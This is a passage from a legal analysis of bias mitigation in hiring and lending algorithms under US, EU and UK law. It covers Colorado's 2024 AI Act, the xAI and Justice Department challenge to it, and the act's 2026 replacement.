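Kim argues that Ho and Xiang concede too much by starting with affirmative action. A court should first ask whether a correction is discrimination at all, and often it isn't. An employer that discovers its supervisors underrate Black employees can remove those ratings from the training data. White applicants lose an advantage they were never entitled to. Kim considers it equally lawful to change a poorly chosen prediction target, as in the hospital algorithm. Ranking people within racial groups to reach proportional results is probably unlawful.

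Kim also argues that model multiplicity makes causation hard to prove. Equally accurate models can give the same person different predictions, so a rejected applicant can't easily show that they would have succeeded if the developer had ignored race.

That argument works best for pre-processing and in-processing, and it works there only if the developer has not already built an uncorrected model. With separate cut-offs, the original scores are on file and show exactly who lost a place. Lenders that build the most accurate model before testing for disparities also have an uncorrected model to compare against.

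Kim goes further and argues that a model may sometimes use race at decision time. Ho and Xiang give an example in which optional computer science courses predict success as a programmer for most applicants, but not for minority applicants, who often avoided the courses because they felt unwelcome. Suppose the best prediction is 40 points plus 5 per course for a white applicant, and 60 points for a Black applicant however many courses they took. A white applicant would then score below a Black applicant with two courses, at 50 points, and above with six, at 70.

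Such a model doesn't consistently favour either group, which is why Kim would not call it disparate treatment. It may well be more accurate. But the white applicant with two courses and the Black applicant with six can each show that their score would have been 10 points higher if they were of another race. Title VII protects individuals, so the employer's position is weak, and weaker still if the score counts as a test.

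### Hiding race at decision time

Vendors of hiring software often advertise the usual compromise of using the protected characteristic only in training. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show a problem with this when the training aims at demographic parity. If the model doesn't take sex as an input, it can close the gap in selection rates only by scoring applicants higher for traits that are more common among women, whether or not those traits are relevant to the job.

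Their example uses simulated hiring data that includes hair length. Past decisions in the data depended only on experience, and men had more of it. A model trained for parity learned to score applicants with long hair higher. It rejected some short-haired women whom an ordinary model would have accepted, and it accepted some long-haired men.

In a smaller invented example of this, the ordinary rule hires anyone with at least 9 years of experience. The group-blind rule adds 3 points for long hair and hires anyone with at least 10 points. The third rule requires 9 years from men and 8 from women.

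| Applicant | Years | Ordinary rule | Group-blind rule | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, short hair | 9 | Hired | Rejected | Hired |
| Woman, long hair | 8 | Rejected | Hired | Hired |
| Woman, long hair | 7 | Rejected | Hired | Rejected |
| Man, short hair | 12 | Hired | Hired | Hired |
| Man, short hair | 9 | Hired | Rejected | Hired |
| Man, long hair | 8 | Rejected | Hired | Rejected |

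Both corrected rules hire two women and two men, but the group-blind rule rejects the most experienced woman and hires the other two. Separate cut-offs keep the order within each group, because they only go further down the women's ranking. A developer can set them so that no woman loses a job she would otherwise have got. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for any given selection rates, separate cut-offs based on the best available predictions are at least as accurate as any group-blind rule.

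Real proxies are less absurd than hair length but can do more harm. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes a model of this kind for university admissions, which favours applicants in fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human–computer interaction, over those in machine learning. A woman who applies to study machine learning is at a disadvantage because few women have done so before her. According to the paper, the incentives this creates could deepen the inequality the correction was meant to reduce.

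Some group-blind methods, such as removing an unreliable variable or choosing the fairer of two equally accurate models, need not reward irrelevant traits. The problem arises when a model must reach parity and the relevant traits differ between groups. Kim considers the legal status of such automated corrections uncertain, and thinks they are safer if the developer can give a substantive reason for each change. An employer whose model used hair length could give no such reason. It would avoid a direct comparison between men and women with identical records, but would struggle to show that its model was job-related. American law thus discourages separate cut-offs, which keep the best-qualified people in each group, and leaves more room for group-blind corrections, which may not keep them.

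### Equal merit in Europe

EU law also limits how far an employer can favour a disadvantaged group, but the limit depends more on how the candidates compare than on timing. The EU's Court of Justice developed this limit in three cases about women in public employment.

In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court rejected a law in the German state of Bremen that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule for teachers in North Rhine-Westphalia, because the employer assessed every candidate objectively and could still choose a man if reasons specific to him tipped the balance. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better-qualified one of the other sex, unless the difference in qualifications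 was very large.

If the score is a fair measure of merit, separate cut-offs fail under *Abrahamsson* because they would select a woman with 50 points over a man with 60. Preferring the woman when both have 60 points could be lawful under *Marschall*, but only if someone considers the individual candidates. Software that always applied this preference would resemble the rule rejected in *Kalanke*.

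Section 159 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 allows a similar tie-break in recruitment and promotion. An employer may prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group if that candidate is "as qualified as" the other and the preference is proportionate. The employer must not have a policy of favouring the group, so it can't program the tie-break into a model as a standing rule.

Deciding when two scores count as equal is harder when a model predicts numbers than when it predicts categories. A model that scores people to one decimal place produces few exact ties, even though the difference between 71.2 and 71.3 probably means nothing. An employer could treat scores within the model's margin of error as equal, but if the band is too wide, the employer starts to favour less qualified people. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled against Cheshire Police, which had treated 127 candidates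 who passed its selection process as equally qualified and then given preference to under-represented groups. The tribunal did not accept that all 127 were equally qualified.

A tie-break would have changed little in New Haven, where the ten highest scorers on the lieutenant's exam were all white. A tie-break also has no equivalent when a model sets a premium or a salary, because people are not competing for one place.

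## Colorado's AI Act and the claim that mitigation is itself discrimination

In 2026 the AI company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged a Colorado law, arguing that a state violates the Constitution if it requires companies to prevent unintended bias in their models. They said companies could comply only by discriminating. This objection is much broader than that of New Haven's firefighters, who challenged one city's handling of one set of exam results. No court has ruled on the argument, and Colorado has since replaced the law. But if a court accepted it, the ruling would also limit Congress and the other states, whereas a federal agency can withdraw only its own rules.

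### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to AI systems that were a substantial factor in a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident, meaning a decision about education, employment, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. This included decisions about the cost or terms of a service as well as its denial, so the act covered models that set interest rates and models that reject loans.

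The act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. These characteristics included race, sex, age and disability, as well as genetic information, reproductive health, veteran status and limited proficiency in English. The word "unlawful" suggests that other laws would still determine which disparities counted as discrimination.

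Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A developer had to tell its customers what kinds of data it had trained the system on, how it had tested for discrimination and what it had done to reduce the risk. A deployer had to assess each system's impact every year and check that it was not causing discrimination. Anyone who received an unfavourable decision could ask for the reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. A company that discovered discrimination had 90 days to report it to the state attorney general, who alone could enforce the act.

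The act did not name a measure of bias, set a minimum impact ratio or require any particular correction. If a company followed the listed procedures, the law presumed that it had used reasonable care.

The definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded two uses of a system. A company could use one solely to test itself for discrimination, or solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The second exemption became a main target of the lawsuit.

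Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024, but Workforce Bulletin (2024) reported that he urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. In a letter, he also objected that the act regulated results regardless of intent. Lawmakers later postponed the act's start from February to June 2026.

### The equal protection argument

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued the attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026. According to Baker Botts (2026), a law firm, xAI argued among other things that the act violated free speech by forcing it to change Grok's training and outputs. Its equal protection claim brought in the Justice Department, which joined the case on 24 April. LawFuel (2026) reports that the federal government had never before tried to invalidate a state AI law.

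The department's main argument is that the act compels discrimination. The act made companies responsible for unlawful impact, even if no one intended it, and required them to look for the risk and act on it before any court had found a violation. Almost every model produces some disparity between groups, and a company can't be sure which disparities a court would excuse. The department therefore predicted that companies would adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared. Its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, called this "demographic calibration". Calibrating results by race means giving some people worse results because of their race.

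The claim also requires that Colorado be responsible for what companies did under pressure from its law, because the Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution binds governments, not private companies. There is some precedent for this. In *Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod v. FCC* (1998), a federal appeals court struck down hiring rules for broadcasters that set no quotas but pressed stations to hire with race in mind. If a court treated Colorado's act the same way, it would apply strict scrutiny, and the state would have to show that it had a compelling reason to use race and used it no more than necessary.

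xAI had prepared for that step. According to KUNC (2026), it argued that the act contained no legislative findings that algorithmic discrimination existed. Courts applying strict scrutiny usually want evidence of specific past discrimination, not a general belief that society has been unfair.

The Justice Department (2026) also argued that the diversity exemption was a carve-out for discriminatory algorithms, meaning that Colorado banned discrimination in general but permitted it for purposes the state approved of. In *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down an amendment to California's constitution that let property owners refuse to sell or rent to anyone they chose, because it involved the state in private discrimination. But the Court did not require states to ban all private discrimination, so exempting some conduct from a ban is not automatically unconstitutional.

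### Replies from the text of the act

Colorado has not had to answer either complaint, because the court suspended the deadlines within three weeks of xAI's filing. The state could draw several replies from the act itself.

The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination protected everyone. An employer that lowered its cut-off for Black applicants would have disfavoured white applicants because of their race, which is also algorithmic discrimination if it is unlawful. The act therefore prohibited most of the calibration that the department said it compelled. The department could respond that companies would face liability either way and would choose the risk they considered smaller. But employers have long faced the same problem under Title VII, and in the New Haven case the Supreme Court left disparate impact claims in place and required strong evidence before an employer acts on race.

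When regulators examined American lenders for disparate impact, the lenders that Black and colleagues studied mostly kept race out of model development, nearly the opposite of what the department predicted. But lenders are only one industry, and a few did use racial data to choose among finished models, which the department might count as calibration.

The diversity exemption was also narrower than the department's description. It covered systems used solely to expand a pool, for example by showing job advertisements to people who would not otherwise see them. It would not cover a system that also ranked the people who then applied, because ranking is another purpose. The wording is less clear about customer pools. A lender that approved more minority borrowers by lowering the cut-off for them could argue that it was expanding its customer pool. Even then, the exemption would protect the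 lender only from liability under this act, and federal credit law would still forbid separate cut-offs by race.

If strict scrutiny did apply to the exemption, Colorado would probably lose on the words "redress historical discrimination", which don't refer to any particular wrong. But a court could strike out those words and leave the duty of care in place.

### How far the Harvard ruling reaches

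The most recent major authority for the department's position is *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (SFFA, 2023), in which the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court objected that race decided the outcome for some applicants and that, because places were limited, an advantage for some was a disadvantage for others. It also found that the universities' goals were too vague to measure and that the preferences had no end point.

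*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that the law can still require companies to search for fairer models despite the ruling. It points out that the Equal Protection Clause does not apply directly to private companies, and that civil rights statutes already require them to avoid unnecessary disparate impacts. It also notes that the Court disapproved of race as a "determinative tip" for individual applicants. A company that compares finished models and applies one to everybody does not give any individual such a tip.

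The point about private companies is weaker here. Harvard is private, but the ruling applied to it through Title VI because it takes federal money. The Colorado case is against a state, and the Equal Protection Clause binds states directly. Colorado therefore has to rely more on the distinction between tipping individual decisions and choosing a rule for everyone.

SFFA did not settle whether a government may choose a neutral rule partly for its racial effect. A Virginia school board had done this at Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, a selective public school. The board dropped the entrance exam and reserved places for the best students at each middle school, and the Asian American share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. The people choosing students did not know the applicants' race. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to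 hear the case in 2024, with two justices dissenting. The Court's refusal set no precedent, but it left in place a ruling that helps anyone defending a group-blind correction.

The Supreme Court has also considered a milder form of the compulsion argument. When it confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, it warned that liability based on statistics alone could push people towards quotas and raise serious constitutional questions. It therefore required claimants to identify the policy that caused the disparity and let defendants justify that policy. SFFA did not overrule this decision. If "unlawful" impact in Colorado's act meant impact that fails such a test, the act had the same safeguards. However, a company had to apply the test to itself in advance, and it risked a state investigation if it got the answer wrong.

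### The replacement and the suspended lawsuit

On 14 May 2026 Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaces the 2024 act and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, requires no annual impact assessment and contains no diversity exemption. Companies must tell people when an automated system will materially influence a consequential decision. If the decision is unfavourable, they must explain the system's role within 30 days. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

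These rights help a person whose file contains a mistake, but they are unlikely to reveal bias against a group. Suppose a model rejects 60% of women and 40% of equally qualified men. Each rejected woman can learn which kinds of data the employer used, but not how the model treated everyone else. The reviewer sees one application at a time and may find nothing wrong with it.

The new law also treats amounts less strictly than refusals. A higher price or a worse interest rate counts as an adverse outcome only if it is likely to limit, delay or effectively deny someone's access to the service, or fundamentally alter it. A borrower who is charged 14% instead of 10% but can still afford the loan may therefore have no right to an explanation. A decision that materially reduces someone's compensation, however, counts as adverse without having to meet this condition.

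Liability for discrimination now depends on the state's existing laws, mainly the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. Courts must divide the fault between developer and deployer, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own conduct to the other. This gives software vendors a reason to test for bias even without a duty to do so. Many organisations are exempt, as the privacy group EPIC (2026) complains. They include most health care providers and, for their insurance business, insurers subject to Colorado's 2021 insurance law.

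The lawsuit is still open. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement that covers the 2024 act and any replacement passed in the same session. Within 28 days after the state adopts final rules, xAI must ask the court to block the law. The attorney general can't act on violations that occur before the court rules on that request or in the 14 days after the ruling. As worded, the order protects every company, not just xAI.

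The state published draft rules in October 2026 but had not adopted final ones by the end of that month. If it adopts them on 20 December, xAI will have until 17 January to file. The new law would then be in force for weeks or months before anyone could be penalised for breaking it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least another year. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that this promise isn't binding.

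xAI can still challenge the disclosure rules as compelled speech. Its equal protection claim has lost both of its targets, the duty of care and the exemption. To revive it, xAI would have to attack the Anti-Discrimination Act itself, which would be a challenge to ordinary discrimination law and not just to a law about AI.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Justice Department's argument against Colorado repeats the reasoning of an April 2025 executive order, in which President Trump said that disparate impact liability all but forces businesses to consider race. He told agencies to make enforcing that liability a low priority. He also told the attorney general to begin repealing the Title VI regulations on disparate impact and to consider whether state disparate impact laws were unconstitutional.

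The changes to the federal rules on credit and health care followed, as did the proposal to withdraw the EEOC's guidelines. The Transportation and Education Departments also pulled back from disparate impact in 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing it in August. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) notes that the housing department has proposed rescinding its disparate impact rule too. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026) reports that a separate order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that the White House considered too burdensome. The administration has continued to treat Colorado as an example. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July singled out the 2024 act, which the state had already repealed.

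None of these actions can amend a statute, so employees, tenants and home buyers can still bring disparate impact claims, and states can enforce their own laws. The actions have the most effect where enforcement depended on the government, as under Title VI and in examinations of lenders.

A constitutional ruling would not have these limits. If courts accepted that a duty to prevent unintended disparities is itself racial discrimination, the same reasoning would threaten Title VII's disparate impact provision, the Fair Housing Act and every similar state law. Private lawsuits would then fail as well. Neither Congress nor a later administration could reverse such a ruling.

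### Which corrections the argument would reach

The effect on bias mitigation would depend on how broadly a court ruled. A narrow ruling would forbid states to require that a person's race affect that person's result, while a broad ruling would forbid them to require any change made to reduce a racial disparity. The table shows what a state could probably still require under each.

| Required step | Narrow ruling | Broad ruling |
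|---|---|---|
| Measure disparities | Yes | Yes, if no duty to correct follows |
| Choose the fairer of two finished models | Yes | No |
| Retrain with new weights or a fairness penalty | Usually | No |
| Adjust individual results by race | No | No |

A law like New York City's, which requires employers to audit for bias but not to correct it, should survive even a broad ruling that mitigation is discrimination. Measuring statistical disparities treats nobody differently, and federal agencies still use them as evidence of intentional discrimination. The law is more vulnerable to xAI's free speech argument, because employers have to publish the results.

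The two rulings differ most on choosing between models. Suppose an employer can invite ten people and has two equally accurate models. Model X would invite eight white and two Black applicants. Model Y would replace two of those white applicants and one of the Black applicants with one other white applicant and two other Black applicants, for a total of seven white and three Black. If the employer chooses Y for its smaller gap, one Black applicant loses an interview and one white applicant gains one. Nobody's result would change if they had given a different race on the form. If the employer instead kept X and adjusted the cut-offs by race until it invited seven white and three Black applicants, one white applicant would lose an interview to a Black applicant solely because of race.

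Under SFFA, a state clearly may not require the moved cut-offs. SFFA gives much less support for striking down the choice of Y, and the Virginia school case supports allowing it. To strike it down, a court would have to hold that motive alone makes a rule unlawful, even when the rule treats everyone alike.

Retraining is harder to classify. The finished model need not receive an applicant's race, but if its other inputs reveal it, retraining comes close to adjusting individual results. A state's law would be easier to defend if it required companies to fix problems they can describe without reference to race, such as biased performance ratings in the training data or a prediction target that measures spending instead of illness.

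The number of people who could object also depends on whether the model predicts a category or an amount. With separate cut-offs for each race, only applicants near a cut-off would have a claim, but almost everyone in the losing group would have one if interest rates or salaries were converted by race.

Even a broad ruling would mainly concern race. Courts apply a less demanding test to government distinctions by sex, and a very lenient one to distinctions by age or disability. So a state could probably still require companies to prevent disparities that harm older or disabled people, whom the 2024 act also covered.

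A ruling against Colorado also wouldn't directly stop a company from correcting its model voluntarily, because the Equal Protection Clause doesn't bind private companies. But if a court held that choosing a model for its racial effect is racial discrimination, rejected applicants would cite that reasoning under Title VII and the credit laws, which do bind private companies. Companies would then have no duty to look for a fairer model and would face a new legal risk if they chose one.
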